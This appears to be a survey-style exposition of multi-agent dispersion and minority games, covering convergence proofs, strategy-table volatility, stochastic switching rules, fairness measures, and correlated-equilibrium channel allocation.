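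Even the principle that lone agents should stay and nobody should join them has exceptions. In one of Alpern and Reyniers's variants, agent 1 can use only places 1 and 2, agent 2 only places 2 and 3, agent 3 only places 3 and 4, and agent 4 only places 4 and 1. Suppose agents 1 and 4 share place 1, agent 2 is alone at place 2, and agent 3 is alone at place 4. Only agents 2 and 3 can use the empty place 3, so if lone agents never move and nobody joins them, agents 1 and 4 can never separate.

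### Proofs of the growth rates

Grenager and colleagues proved only that the basic strategy disperses n agents over n actions in fewer than e × n rounds on average, where e is about 2.72, and this bound is loose. A given agent picks an action nobody else picks with probability ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ⁻¹. This chance only improves as other agents settle and the game shrinks, so the agent waits at most (n/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹ rounds on average, which is less than e. The time until all n agents are alone cannot exceed the sum of their n waiting times, which gives the bound.

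This bound is linear, while the simulations suggested logarithmic growth. They differ because the proof adds up the agents' waits as if they happened one after another, when they actually overlap. For ten agents, the bound is about 26 rounds and the true average is 4.8, counting the initial placement.

Even-Dar and Mansour's *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting* proves that, with high probability, the number of rounds needed to disperse grows at most logarithmically with the number of agents. Whatever has happened so far, an agent who is not yet alone on her action has at least a 1/e chance of being alone after the next round. Her chance of still sharing after t rounds is therefore at most (1 − 1/e)ᵗ, and the chance that any of the n agents is still sharing is at most n times that. For 1,000 agents, this bound falls below 1% after 26 rounds.

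Computer scientists knew an equivalent rule from graph colouring, where each node of a network must get a colour that none of its neighbours has. Each node proposes a random colour that is still available and keeps it if no neighbour proposed the same one. When all nodes are neighbours of each other, this rule is the same as the basic strategy. *Near-Optimal Distributed Degree+1 Coloring* (2021) credits the logarithmic bound for this procedure to Johansson in 1999, three years before Grenager and colleagues posed their question.

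For freeze, Grenager and colleagues could prove only a quadratic bound, although their simulations suggested linear growth. The proof of a linear bound came from research on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards she has to learn. In *Multi-Player Bandits*, Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015) studied players who earn nothing from an arm when they collide on it and who don't know how many players there are. Each player first tries arms at random to learn which are best and to estimate the number of players, N, from how often she collides. She then applies the freeze rule to the N best arms. In this step, which Rosenski and colleagues call musical chairs, a player needs at most e²N rounds on average to settle, or about 7.4N.

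*Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) bounds the time until everyone has settled. When u of n players are still looking, u arms are free, and each free arm gets exactly one of these players with probability (u/n)(1 − 1/n)ᵘ⁻¹. On average, at least u²/(en) players therefore settle per round, so the group has u players still looking for at most about en/u² rounds. Summing over u gives at most (eπ²/6)n rounds, or about 4.5n. The last few players take most of this time, which is why freeze cannot match the basic strategy.

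Both rules depend on an agent keeping her place once she is alone. *Dispersion processes* (Cooper, McDowell and colleagues, 2017) studies a process without this guarantee. An agent who is alone stays only until another lands on her place, and then both jump to random places. The agents disperse in logarithmic time if they number less than half the places by any fixed margin, but they need exponential time if they number more than half by a fixed margin.

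The threshold is one half because, once nearly everyone has settled, an agent who is still jumping either lands on a free place and stops, or lands on a settled agent and sets both jumping. If more than half the places are taken, each jump leaves more than one agent jumping on average, so the jumping never dies out. *Dispersion on the Complete Graph* (De Ambroggio, Makai and Panagiotou, 2023) found that at the threshold, the time to disperse grows with the square root of the number of places. Cooper and colleagues show that if agents who share a place jump only half the time, the threshold rises to three quarters of the places.

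When many agents share a few actions, the time they take to disperse depends much more on the number of actions than on the number of agents. Even-Dar and Mansour analysed BALANCE, a strategy closely related to the extended strategy, in which agents who leave a crowded action favour the emptiest ones. With n agents and c actions, it takes on the order of log log n + log c rounds. The log log n term arises because an action with d too many agents loses d agents on average, with a random error of about √d. An excess of a million therefore shrinks to around a thousand in one round and to a few dozen in the next.

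BALANCE requires agents to know whether their action is above the average load. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing*, by Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues, studies agents who see only the load on their own action and on one other action picked at random. An agent moves only if the other load is lower by at least two, and then with probability 1 minus the ratio of the lower load to the higher one. If agents always moved in that case, most of them could swing back and forth between two actions. The expected time to balance the loads is at most on the order of log log n + c⁴ rounds. It grows at least linearly with c, while the time for BALANCE grows logarithmically.

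### Whether self-interested agents would follow the rules

All these speeds assume that every agent follows the rule. That is reasonable when a designer controls the agents, but it doesn't show that a self-interested agent would obey. Rosenski and colleagues state this assumption, and a player in their game has good reason to break the rule. Some arms give higher rewards than others, and whoever settles on the worst one is stuck there. A player who stayed on the best arm from the first round would eventually have it to herself, because the others settle only on an arm where they find themselves alone.

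When the actions are identical, an agent gains nothing by refusing to move. Alpern and Reyniers proved that in the selfish version of their game, no agent can gain by departing from the basic strategy if everyone else follows it, whatever has happened so far. Suppose r agents are not yet alone. One of them who follows the strategy can expect (r − 1)/r companions in the next round, while joining a lone agent would give her exactly one.

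This result depends on the payoffs. *Social Distancing, Gathering, Search Games* (2021) describes a game in which players start together at one end of a line of places, and the first to be alone at a place share a prize. Each player chooses only her probability of staying put in each round. With three players and three places, the game has no equilibrium.

Even when all actions are alike, a selfish agent may not want to follow BALANCE exactly. Suppose 400 users are on one link and 200 on an identical one. Under BALANCE, each user on the crowded link moves with probability 1/4, which gives both links an expected load of 300. But a user on the crowded link can expect 299.25 of the other users to be on her link and 299.75 on the other, so she does better by staying. Even-Dar and Mansour lower the probability to 99.5/399, just under 1/4, which makes these two expected numbers equal. They prove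 that rules adjusted so that no user can lower her expected load in the next round by deviating are about as fast as BALANCE.

When agents see only one alternative, it is harder to design a rule that is fast and that no agent has a reason to break. Berenbrink and colleagues first consider a version of their rule that also lets agents move to an action whose load is lower by just one. Every action then has the same expected load in the next round, so no agent has a reason to deviate, but the time to reach an even spread can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Forbidding those moves makes the rule fast, but an agent can then lower its expected load by at most one unit by deviating.

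## How do adaptive agents behave in the repeated minority game?

Grenager, Powers and Shoham looked for one rule that a designer could install in every agent. Challet and Zhang instead gave each minority-game player her own random set of rules and let her follow whichever had the best record so far. Nobody checks that the rules work well together. Physicists have studied how close such a group comes to an even split in repeated play.

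### Strategy tables

After each round, everyone learns which side won but not by how much. A player bases her next choice on the last m winning sides, which make up the history, and m is the length of her memory. She holds a few strategy tables, each of which lists a side for every possible history. For m = 2, one such table is:

| Last two winning sides, older first | Side to choose |
|---|---|
| A, A | B |
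| A, B | A |
| B, A | A |
| B, B | B |

If A won two rounds ago and B won the last round, a player using this table chooses A. If A then wins, the history becomes B then A, and she chooses A again.

There are four histories when m = 2, and a table can list either side for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. In general there are 2ᵐ histories and 2 to the power 2ᵐ tables, which gives 256 tables for m = 3 and more than four billion for m = 5.

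At the start, each player draws a few tables at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, each of her tables earns a point if it listed the winning side, whether or not she used it. She then plays the table with the most points and breaks ties with a coin toss. Suppose Ann holds the table above and a second one that lists A, A, B, B for the same four histories. If the history is B, A and side B wins, only the second table earns a point. If the two tables were tied before, she plays the second one next.

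### Volatility and its two reference points

The players as a group miss out on points whenever the split is more uneven than it has to be. Volatility measures this loss as the squared difference between the numbers of players on the two sides, averaged over many rounds and divided by the total number of players, n. Since the difference is about zero on average, volatility is its variance per player.

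If everyone flips a fair coin, the squared difference averages n, so the volatility is 1. If the group always reaches a maximal-dispersion outcome, the difference is 1 and the volatility is 1/n, about 0.001 for 1,001 players.

Players in a large group do quite well by choosing sides with a coin flip. With 1,001 players, this produces an average of about 488 winners per round out of a possible 500. Better coordination can therefore add at most about 12 winners per round on average, while crowding onto one side can reduce the number of winners by hundreds.

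In Challet and Zhang's simulations with 1,001 players, the swings in attendance were smaller with a memory of 8 than with 6, and smaller still with 10. They described players with longer memories as having larger brains and concluded that such players cope with each other better.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, found that this improvement has a limit. They simulated 32 games of 10,000 rounds for each memory length, with 101 players holding two tables each. With short memories, volatility was far above 1 and varied widely from game to game, depending on which tables the players had drawn. Volatility fell below 1 as memory grew, reached its minimum at m = 6, and then rose slowly back towards 1.

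They also varied the group size from 11 to 1,001. When they plotted volatility against the ratio 2ᵐ/n, the number of histories per player, the results for all group sizes and memory lengths fell on nearly the same curve. At low ratios, volatility is inversely proportional to the ratio, so doubling the number of players without changing their memory doubles the volatility.

Savit and colleagues found the lowest volatility near a ratio of 0.5. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina solved the model for very large groups whose players have two tables each. Their paper, *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, shows that the model's behaviour changes at a ratio of 0.3374. The two figures are compatible, because Chakraborti and colleagues report that the minimum becomes deeper and moves to lower ratios as groups grow. The formulas for very large groups give a volatility of about 0.11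 at the transition. If that held for 1,001 players, the sides would typically differ by about 11 players, compared with 32 for coin flips and 1 for maximal dispersion.

### Why short memories cause crowding

Savit and colleagues explain the crowded phase by following what happens each time the same history comes up. Suppose 1,001 players have short memories, so that many of them hold similar tables. The first time the history A, B occurs, all tables have the same record, and the players split about evenly. If A wins narrowly, every table that lists A for this history earns a point.

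The next time the history occurs, players who have a table listing A prefer to use it. Only the quarter of players whose tables both list B are sure to choose B, so about 75% choose A, and A loses heavily. The tables that list B then earn a point, which levels the scores again, so the third occurrence resembles the first.

By the same reasoning, if each player had five tables, about 97% of players would choose the same side, since only one in 32 would have five tables that all list the other side. This fits Challet and Zhang's finding that players do worse on average when they have more tables.

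For m = 2, the winning sides can settle into a repeating cycle of eight rounds, such as B, B, B, A, B, A, A, A. In *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, Wong, Lim and Gao show that each two-round history occurs twice in such a cycle, followed once by a win for A and once by a win for B. Every table is therefore right exactly half the time. But a player who remembered three rounds could predict every winner, because each three-round history occurs only once per cycle.

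Savit and colleagues saw the same thing in a game with 101 players and a memory of 4 rounds. After each of the 16 possible four-round histories, the two sides were equally likely to win, but five-round histories helped predict the winner. The players had removed only the patterns they could use. This may be why players with longer memories won more often when Challet and Zhang put players with memories of 1 to 10 rounds in the same game. The advantage levelled off at a memory of about 6.

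### Crowds and anti-crowds

A group of players with the same table may not add to volatility, because other players may hold the opposite table, which lists the other side for every history. If 30 players use one table and 10 use its opposite, 10 from each group cancel out and the other 20 move as a block. The block contributes 20² = 400 to the squared difference, whereas 40 players flipping coins would contribute 40 on average. If 22 players use the table and 18 use its opposite, the block has four players and contributes 16, less than the coin flips would.

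This way of adding up volatility is called the crowd–anticrowd theory. Ho, Man and colleagues, in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, use a simplified form in which any two tables are identical, opposite, or in agreement on exactly half the histories. Only 2 × 2ᵐ tables are needed to represent the full set, so for m = 2, 8 tables represent all 16. This is why volatility depends on how n compares with 2ᵐ rather than with the far larger number of possible tables.

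When 2ᵐ/n is low, many players hold the same or a very similar table, so a large crowd uses the table with the best score. Its opposite has the worst score, so players who hold it mostly use their other table, and almost nobody offsets the crowd. Near the minimum, the crowds are smaller and closer in size to the groups using the opposite tables. When the ratio is high, hardly any two players hold the same or opposite tables, so the players behave like independent coin flippers.

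Chakraborti and colleagues explain the transition by counting conditions. Below the transition, neither side has an advantage after any history. This requires meeting 2ᵐ conditions, one per history, which players can help do by adjusting how often they use each of their two tables. The share of time a player uses a table cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so many players end up stuck on one table and can't adjust any further. At the transition, about two thirds of the players are stuck and the remaining third are just enough to meet all the conditions, which gives about three players per history. If there are more players than this, the extra freedom lets them swing back and forth together.

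### Why players abandon an even split

Even at the best ratio, the group does not settle into a maximal-dispersion outcome, partly because of how players score the tables they did not use. Suppose five players split {3,2}, and a player in the group of three has another table that listed the winning side. That table earns a point, although her switching would have made the other side the majority. This scoring therefore gives all three losers a reason to leave an equilibrium.

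Challet, Marsili and Zecchina corrected this error by giving each table the payoff it would really have earned, counting the player's own effect on the result. The group then reached a Nash equilibrium in which each player always uses the same table, and volatility was far lower. The correction is tiny for one player in one round, but it adds up over many rounds. Challet and colleagues note that players who don't know what they would have earned can approximate the correction by giving a small bonus to the table in use. In the crowded phase, even a very small bonus lowers volatility substantially.

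Volatility also falls when players react less alike or less strongly. Wong and colleagues gave each player's tables random starting scores, so that players holding the same pair of tables no longer switched between them at the same moment. This greatly reduced volatility in the crowded phase but had no effect above the transition.

Bottazzi, Devetag and Dosi (2001), in *Adaptive Learning and Emergent Coordination in Minority Games*, had 101 players choose between their tables at random, favouring the higher-scoring one. If the players respond only weakly to differences in score, crowding largely disappears. With short memories and very weak responses, volatility falls to about 0.5. A memory near the best length gives nearly twice that efficiency. However, players who respond weakly take much longer to settle. Bottazzi and colleagues argue that earlier simulations made such players look no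 better than coin flippers only because the simulations stopped too soon.

### Does the history have to be real?

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna tested whether players in the original model learn from the past, as they seem to. In each round, he showed all the players the same random string of m winning sides instead of the real history, and they used their tables as before. With 101 players, the curve of volatility against memory matched that of the original game.

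The invented history had to be the same for everyone. When each player saw a different one, the results were no better or worse than coin flipping. Cavagna concluded that memory length matters only because it determines how many tables are possible, and that players do not forecast by understanding the past. On this view, giving Challet and Zhang's players larger brains only increases the number of possible tables.

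Two replies found that real and invented histories give different results, in different parts of the curve. In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili compared the two versions over a wide range of ratios. The results agreed below the transition, but above it real histories gave lower volatility. Some histories there tend to favour one side, so in the real sequence of winners some histories occur more often than others. This reduces the effective number of histories, and so the effective ratio, which moves the group closer to the volatility minimum.

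Ho and colleagues then simulated groups of up to 3,232 players. When the ratio was below about 0.2, real histories gave higher volatility than invented ones, and the gap grew with the number of players. They argue that earlier groups of about 100 were too small to show the difference.

They attribute the gap to a cycle of 2 × 2ᵐ rounds in real histories. By the end of each cycle, every table has won about equally often, so the scores are level again and players are ready to crowd together. Invented histories have no such cycle, so the scores of a player's tables can drift apart, and she is more likely to stick to one of them.

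Cavagna's main result therefore holds in a weaker form. The overall shape of the curve, with its crowded phase and its minimum, is the same whether or not players see the true past. The exact level of volatility does depend on whether they see it, except for ratios between about 0.2 and the transition, where Ho and colleagues found no difference.

### Letting the losers switch at random

Players can get much closer to maximal dispersion without strategy tables. In *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game* (Reents, Metzler and Kinzel, 2000), every winner stays on her side and every loser switches with a small probability p. Each player needs to know only whether she won and how many players there are, since that number determines how small p must be.

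Suppose each losing player switches with probability p = 2x/n, where x is a small number. About half the players lose in a typical round, so about x of them switch. Reents and colleagues prove that in large groups the squared difference between the sides averages 1 + 4x + (4/3)x², which doesn't depend on n. With x = 1 this average is about 6.3, so 1,001 players have a volatility of about 0.006. As x gets smaller, the average approaches 1, its value at maximal dispersion.

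A switching probability that doesn't shrink as the group grows has the opposite effect. With p = 1/2 and 1,001 players, the group settles into a pattern where about 667 players choose one side, about half of them switch, and about 667 are then on the other side in the next round. The volatility is about 112. *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation*, a study of several learning rules, reports more generally in its summary of the minority game that players who adapt slowly can find a well-coordinated state.

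A small p also makes the group slow to settle. Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011), in *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, say that the settling time grows with the square root of n, while Chakraborti and colleagues say it grows with the logarithm of n. A simple count supports the square root. After a first round of coin flips, the larger side of a group of a million has about 400 players too many on average. If one leaves per round, removing them takes about 400 rounds.

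Dhar and colleagues avoid this delay by making the switching probability depend on how uneven the last split was. With 2M + 1 players, the larger side has at least M + 1. If it has M + 1 + Δ players, each of them switches with a probability of about Δ/(M + 1 + Δ), so about Δ players leave.

The rule applies the idea behind Even-Dar and Mansour's BALANCE to two actions, and the number of rounds likewise grows only as log log n. With 2,001 players, a surplus of 17 falls to about 4 and then to about 2. The rule requires players to know the headcount, whereas players in the original minority game learn only the winning side.

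| Rule | What a player must know | Volatility | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Nothing | 1 | None |
| Two strategy tables, ratio near 0.34 | The last m winning sides | About 0.11 in very large groups | Thousands of rounds in typical simulations |
| Losers switch with probability 2x/n | Whether she won, and n | (1 + 4x + (4/3)x²)/n | Grows as √n |
| Switching depends on the surplus | The headcount on each side, and n | Close to 1/n, apart from occasional resets | Grows as log log n |

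### Would a selfish player follow the rule?

Dhar and colleagues adjust the switching probability so that a player on the larger side does equally well by staying or leaving, assuming that everyone else follows the rule. When the surplus is 1, this requires an average of 1.146 players to leave. A player on the larger side then has about a 32% chance of winning the next round whichever side she chooses. A player on the smaller side has a 68% chance if she stays and a lower chance if she moves.

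No such adjustment works when the split is already as even as possible, with M players on one side and M + 1 on the other. If only players on the larger side might switch, each of them prefers to stay, because one who switched would join at least M others and be certain to lose, while one who stayed would win if somebody else left. If nobody moves, as many players win as possible, but the same M players win every round. Dhar and colleagues also show that for any pair of small switching probabilities, one for each side, players on at least one side have a reason to deviate.

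They therefore have the whole group make a small random reset whenever it reaches an even split. In one of their simulations with 2,001 players, each player switches with a probability of about 1.6%, so about 32 players move. The rule then removes the surplus within a few rounds. Smaller resets waste less, but a given player then takes longer to change sides.

Biswas, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous transition of social efficiencies in the stochastic strategy minority game*, studied a variant in which players misjudge the surplus. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, the group still reaches an even split if players multiply the surplus by any factor between 1 and 2. Doubling it sends twice as many players across as necessary, so the two sides swap sizes, and any larger factor keeps the group swinging back and forth indefinitely.

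Biswas and colleagues also found a way to keep the split as even as possible while still letting the winning side change. One player chooses at random in every round, and everyone else follows the rule. Once the others have split evenly, whichever side the random player picks becomes the majority, so she never wins. She changes sides in half of all rounds, so the winning side changes every two rounds on average.

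## Why can a maximal-dispersion outcome be unfair, and can fairness be restored?

When a minority game with 1,001 players settles into a split of 501 against 500, it is in equilibrium, so the same 500 players win every round and the other 501 never win. The definition of a maximal-dispersion outcome specifies only how many agents choose each action, so it doesn't require players to take turns winning.

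Such a split can still be fair in one sense if chance decided who ended up on which side, because before play began every player was equally likely to win. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, distinguish two kinds of equality. Payoffs are equal beforehand if all players expect the same payoff before play begins, and equal afterwards if they still do once chance has given them different roles. Identical agents who all follow the same strategy always have equality beforehand, but equality afterwards is harder to get.

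### The channel game

Fairness and efficiency conflict most sharply in the game that Cigler and Faltings use to model radio transmission. Two agents share one channel, and each either transmits or stays quiet. An agent earns 1 for transmitting alone and 0 for staying quiet. If both transmit, their signals collide and each loses c.

| | Ben: Quiet | Ben: Transmit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Quiet** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
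| **Ann: Transmit** | 1, 0 | −c, −c |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one agent transmits and the other stays quiet. Both equilibria are maximally dispersed, and both are efficient because the channel carries a message in every round. But the agent that transmits gets the entire payoff.

The mixed equilibrium treats the two agents alike. Suppose Ben transmits with probability p. Ann earns 0 if she stays quiet and (1 − p) − pc on average if she transmits. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 1/(1 + c). Cigler and Faltings give this as the probability of staying quiet, but that probability is c/(1 + c). They correctly give 1/(1 + c) as the probability of transmitting in an earlier paper, *Symmetric Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation* (2012).

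Each agent's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 0. Staying quiet always gives 0, and an agent randomises only if both actions have the same expected payoff, so transmitting must also give 0 on average. If c is 1, each agent transmits half the time. In half of all rounds one of them gets through and gains 1, and in a quarter of rounds they collide and lose 2 between them, so the gains and losses cancel. Reducing c doesn't help, because the agents then transmit more often. At c = 0.1 they collide in about 83% of rounds.

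The conflict between fairness and maximal dispersion is milder in the minority game. If three players all flip coins, each wins when the other two both choose the other side, which has probability 1/4. The expected number of winners is 3/4, compared with 1 at maximal dispersion. With 1,001 players, coin flips reduce the expected number of winners by only about 12 from the maximum of 500, so a large group can have fairness with a small loss of winners.

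Three players cannot share the full prize equally in any equilibrium of a single round. Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini (2007) show in *Discounted and Finitely Repeated Minority Games with Public Signals* that unless all three flip coins, two of them choose opposite sides and the third always loses, although her choice decides which of the other two wins.

### Inequality among players with strategy tables

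Players who learn from past rounds can also end up with unequal results. Ho, Chow and Chau (2014), in *Cooperation Comes With Exploitation*, simulated the minority game with strategy tables and recorded each player's wealth, adding 1 for a win and subtracting 1 for a loss. They measured inequality with a version of the Gini index that allows for negative wealth. This index is 0 when all players have equal wealth and approaches 1 as the differences grow. They averaged the results of 500 games for each setting.

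Inequality was low when memories were short, rose steeply as they grew, and peaked near the memory length at which the group coordinates best. With still longer memories, it fell back towards zero.

Ho, Chow and Chau attribute this to the tables that players happen to hold. With short memories, crowding makes every table win about half the time, and with very long ones everyone does about as well as a coin flipper. Near the best point between these extremes, many players hold only bad tables and keep losing, while others hold the opposite tables, keep using them and win more often. The two groups' choices cancel out in the attendance, which keeps the split close to even.

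Every player drew her tables from the same set, so their chances were equal beforehand. The inequality depends partly on the rule that nobody may replace a bad table, which makes the luck of the draw last for the whole game.

### Correlated equilibrium

In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a concept that removes the conflict in the channel game. Suppose a device flips a fair coin to choose one of the two pure equilibria, then tells Ann and Ben which action to take. If it tells Ann to transmit, she knows Ben will stay quiet, so obeying earns her 1 instead of 0. If it tells her to stay quiet, she knows Ben will transmit, so disobeying would reduce her payoff by c. The same holds for Ben, so neither gains by disobeying. Each has an expected payoff of 1/2, and the channel is never idle.

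This is a correlated equilibrium. In general, agents see signals drawn from a joint probability distribution that they all know, and each agent has a rule that maps her signal to an action. The rules form a correlated equilibrium if no agent could raise her expected payoff by switching to a different rule while the others kept theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and so is any random mixture of correlated equilibria.

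How fair this is depends on how often the device draws. If it draws once and the agents keep their roles, they start with equal chances, but one of them then transmits in every round. If it draws again each round, then over 1,000 rounds each agent typically transmits 500 times, give or take about 16.

The device must also be able to give Ann and Ben different instructions. A coin they can both see doesn't help two identical agents, because they would first have to agree on which of them transmits on heads.

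### Learning what a meaningless signal means

Cigler and Faltings avoid this by combining shared and private randomness. In each round, all agents see the same signal, a number k with K possible values. The signal can come from anything that changes and that everyone can observe, such as a clock, noise on a radio frequency or the decimals of a stock price. The idea of a shared signal came from Cavagna's minority-game experiment, in which all players shared the same invented histories.

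There are N agents and C channels, with at least as many agents as channels. Each agent keeps a table with one entry for every value of the signal, and the entry is either a channel or "stay quiet". At first she fills the table with channels picked at random. When the signal is k, she looks up entry k and does one of two things:

- If the entry is a channel, she transmits on it. If she gets through, she keeps the entry. If she collides, she changes it to "stay quiet" with a fixed back-off probability p.
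- If the entry is "stay quiet", she listens to one channel picked at random. If it is free, she writes that channel into entry k and will transmit on it the next time k comes up.

An agent who is alone on a channel keeps it for that signal value. No listener will join her, because listeners only take channels they found free. The private draws therefore decide who gets which channel at each signal value, and the group switches allocations as the shared signal changes.

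Each value of the signal settles fairly quickly. Take one channel, 64 agents and a back-off probability of 1/2. About half of the remaining contenders drop out after each collision, so after about six rounds one agent or none is left. If none is left, everyone hears a free channel and comes back, and the contest starts again. Cigler and Faltings prove that the chance of reaching a single agent before reaching none is greater than 1 − p. For the general case they show that the expected number of rounds until every signal value has settled is at most on the order of

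(K log K + 2K) × C/(1 − p) × (C + (log N)/p).

In their simulations with 64 agents and 32 channels, the time grew roughly in proportion to K.

Once the agents have settled, they play a pure Nash equilibrium at every signal value. A random mixture of such equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, and it is efficient because every channel always carries exactly one transmission.

### How fair the result is

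Each agent ends up with a channel at a given signal value with probability C/N, independently of the other values. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is the square of the average allocation divided by the average of the squared allocations. If some of the agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the index is the fraction who get something. For their algorithm it comes to

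CK / (CK + N − C).

The fairness index is C/N with a single signal value, as in any pure equilibrium. It approaches 1 as the number of signal values, K, grows, because luck evens out over many independent draws.

The number of signal values, K, has to be quite large when channels are scarce. If K is just N/C, which would be enough for every agent to have exactly one turn, the index is only about 0.5 with one channel and many agents. With 64 agents and one channel, about 36% of the agents never get a turn. For 64 agents, raising the index above 0.9 takes more than 567 signal values with one channel, but only 10 with 32 channels.

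Cigler and Faltings made the allocation fairer by setting each agent's back-off probability to the fraction of signal values at which she currently transmits, so agents who already hold many signal values give way more readily. With half as many channels as agents, the allocation took about as long to settle as with a fixed probability.

Outcomes are less fair when agents arrive at different times. In one simulation with a single channel, a quarter of the agents started together and the others joined one by one. When newcomers tried to transmit at every signal value, the last quarter to arrive got about 4.5 times as much use of the channel as the first quarter. When newcomers knew how many agents there were and claimed only their proportional share, the last quarter got about a fifth as much as the first, because a newcomer has to compete for every value she claims, while an established agent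 has to defend only a few of hers.

Agents who forget what they learned do more damage. With 32 agents, one channel and 160 signal values, giving each agent about a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting over in each round was enough to cut channel use to about 37%, the level when agents transmit at random.

A learning rule can be proven to reach correlated equilibria and still be unfair. Cigler and Faltings also ran two general-purpose learning rules with such proofs, and both always ended in a single pure equilibrium, with the same C agents holding the channels. They report that their own algorithm was built into a real wireless network by Wang and colleagues, who used the transmitted data as the shared signal and carried two to three times as much traffic as a standard random-access protocol.

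### Bullies and quotas

All of this assumes that agents follow the algorithm, but a selfish agent can gain by deviating. If she never backs off after a collision, the others eventually do, and she can take a channel at every value of the signal. The others are then better off leaving her alone than colliding with her. Game theorists call this the "bully" strategy, and Cigler and Faltings acknowledge the problem.

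Danassis and Faltings (2019), in *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, respond with quotas. They keep the algorithm, including the fixed back-off probability, which they describe as a convention of courtesy. They set the number of signal values to N/R, rounded up, where R is the number of resources, and let each agent use a resource at only one of those values. A monitoring authority, such as the access point of a wireless network, records successful uses and punishes agents that exceed the quota, for example by no longer relaying their data. The authority does not need to know the agents' plans.

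The authority could also enforce the quota with artificial money. Every agent starts with the same amount, which is also the fee for using a resource. After a successful use, the authority refunds the fee minus a tiny commission, so the agent can't afford another use in that cycle. After a collision, it refunds the whole fee. At the end of the cycle, it lowers the fee by the same commission so that everyone can afford one use again.

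Under the quota, a bully can still refuse to back off and so get her one place sooner, but she can't take anyone else's. Danassis and Faltings compare the payoff from following the rule with the most that any strategy could earn under the quota. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a payoff one round later counts δ times as much. They prove that for any ε above zero, if δ is close enough to 1, no agent can gain more than a fraction ε by deviating at any point in the game. This holds because the time needed to settle doesn't depend on δ, so the payoff lost during that time becomes negligible for agents who are patient enough.

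The patience they need depends on the size of the group. Danassis and Faltings simulated groups in which the penalty for a collision was 1 and δ was 0.99. The third column of the table follows from their formula for the best possible payoff, 1/(1 − δᴷ).

| Agents | Resources | Most an agent could earn under the quota | Average payoff with the courtesy rule | Average payoff with the best bandit algorithms |
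|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50.3 | 45.4 | −59.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25.4 | 15.7 | −81.0 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.9 | −5.3 | −90.7 |
| 256 | 16 | 6.7 | −23.0 | −95.4 |

The courtesy rule did much better than the bandit algorithms, which kept exploring and colliding. But with 64 agents or more, an agent would have done better by never transmitting, for a payoff of 0, so at this level of patience the rule is not close to an equilibrium for large groups. When Danassis and Faltings assumed that agents didn't mind waiting for an initial period whose length was proportional to the number of agents, resources and signal values, the average payoff rose to 502.5 for 64 agents and 4,057.5 for 256.

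The quota made the allocation perfectly fair, with a Jain index of 1 in every simulation. EXP3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the signal, scored 0.0625 with 256 agents, the same as an equilibrium in which 16 agents hold the 16 resources forever. The courtesy rule settled between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster than EXP3, and its largest runs had 16,384 agents.

### What repetition allows

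Danassis and Faltings argue that, because of bullying, agents cannot reach an outcome that is both efficient and fair without an outside authority. This is true of agents who give way whenever they collide, but not of all repeated games. Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini showed in *A folk theorem for minority games* (2005) that players of the minority game can sustain almost any division of winnings by themselves.

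A folk theorem describes which payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium when they play the same game repeatedly and care about the long run. In this one, 2k + 1 players choose between two rooms, and after each round they learn only which room was more crowded. They can sustain every feasible payoff, meaning any list of average winnings in which each player gets between 0 and 1 and the total is at most k. Renault and colleagues later proved that the same holds approximately if players discount the future only slightly or play a large but finite number of rounds.

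Equal sharing is therefore an equilibrium. With three players, Ann can be alone in the first round, Ben in the second and Carol in the third, with the cycle then repeating, so each wins a third of the time. The players need no threats to sustain this rotation, because the outcome of each round is already an equilibrium of the single round.

However, the theorem also covers the worst case, in which all players choose the same room in almost every round and practically nobody wins. A player who moved to the empty room would win, and nobody would see who had moved, because the announced majority would be the same.

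Renault and colleagues deter this with a punishment that doesn't require knowing who deviated. In the three-player version, Carol chooses Left, and Ann and Ben each choose Left with high probability and Right with a small probability α. If the majority is Left, play continues as before. If it is Right, everyone repeats their last choice forever. If Ann deliberately goes Right, she will probably win that round, but with probability α Ben goes Right too. Ben and Carol then stay in different rooms forever, so whichever room Ann enters is crowded and she never wins again. If players are patient, even a small chance of this is enough to keep Ann indifferent between the two rooms.

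This punishment works because players remember their own past choices as well as the announcements. If they base their choices only on the announcements, the worst case is no longer an equilibrium. With three players, the average number of winners per round is then at least 3/4, the average that coin flips give. The equal division with one winner per round is still possible.

Repetition thus makes fairness possible but doesn't make it likely. The rotation also assumes that Ann knows she is first and Carol knows she is third. Identical players have to work out their positions during play, which turns out to favour equal sharing.

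### Why taking turns helps identical agents settle

The economist V. Bhaskar studied a game in which two players are paid only if they choose different actions, one of which pays more. In an example that Kuzmics and colleagues also use, H pays 2 and L pays 1, but both players get 0 if they choose alike. Identical players must use the same probabilities until the first round in which their choices differ. From then on they can follow a convention, a rule that bases each player's later actions on her choice in that round.

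*Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) compares two conventions. Under the "bourgeois" convention, each player keeps the action she had when they first differed. Under the "egalitarian" convention, they swap actions. Suppose they play two rounds and payoffs in both count equally.

| | Probability of choosing H in round 1 | Chance that they differ in round 1 | Expected total for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
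| No convention | 67% | 44% | 1.33 |
| Bourgeois: keep the action | 71% | 41% | 1.62 |
| Egalitarian: swap | 50% | 50% | 1.83 |

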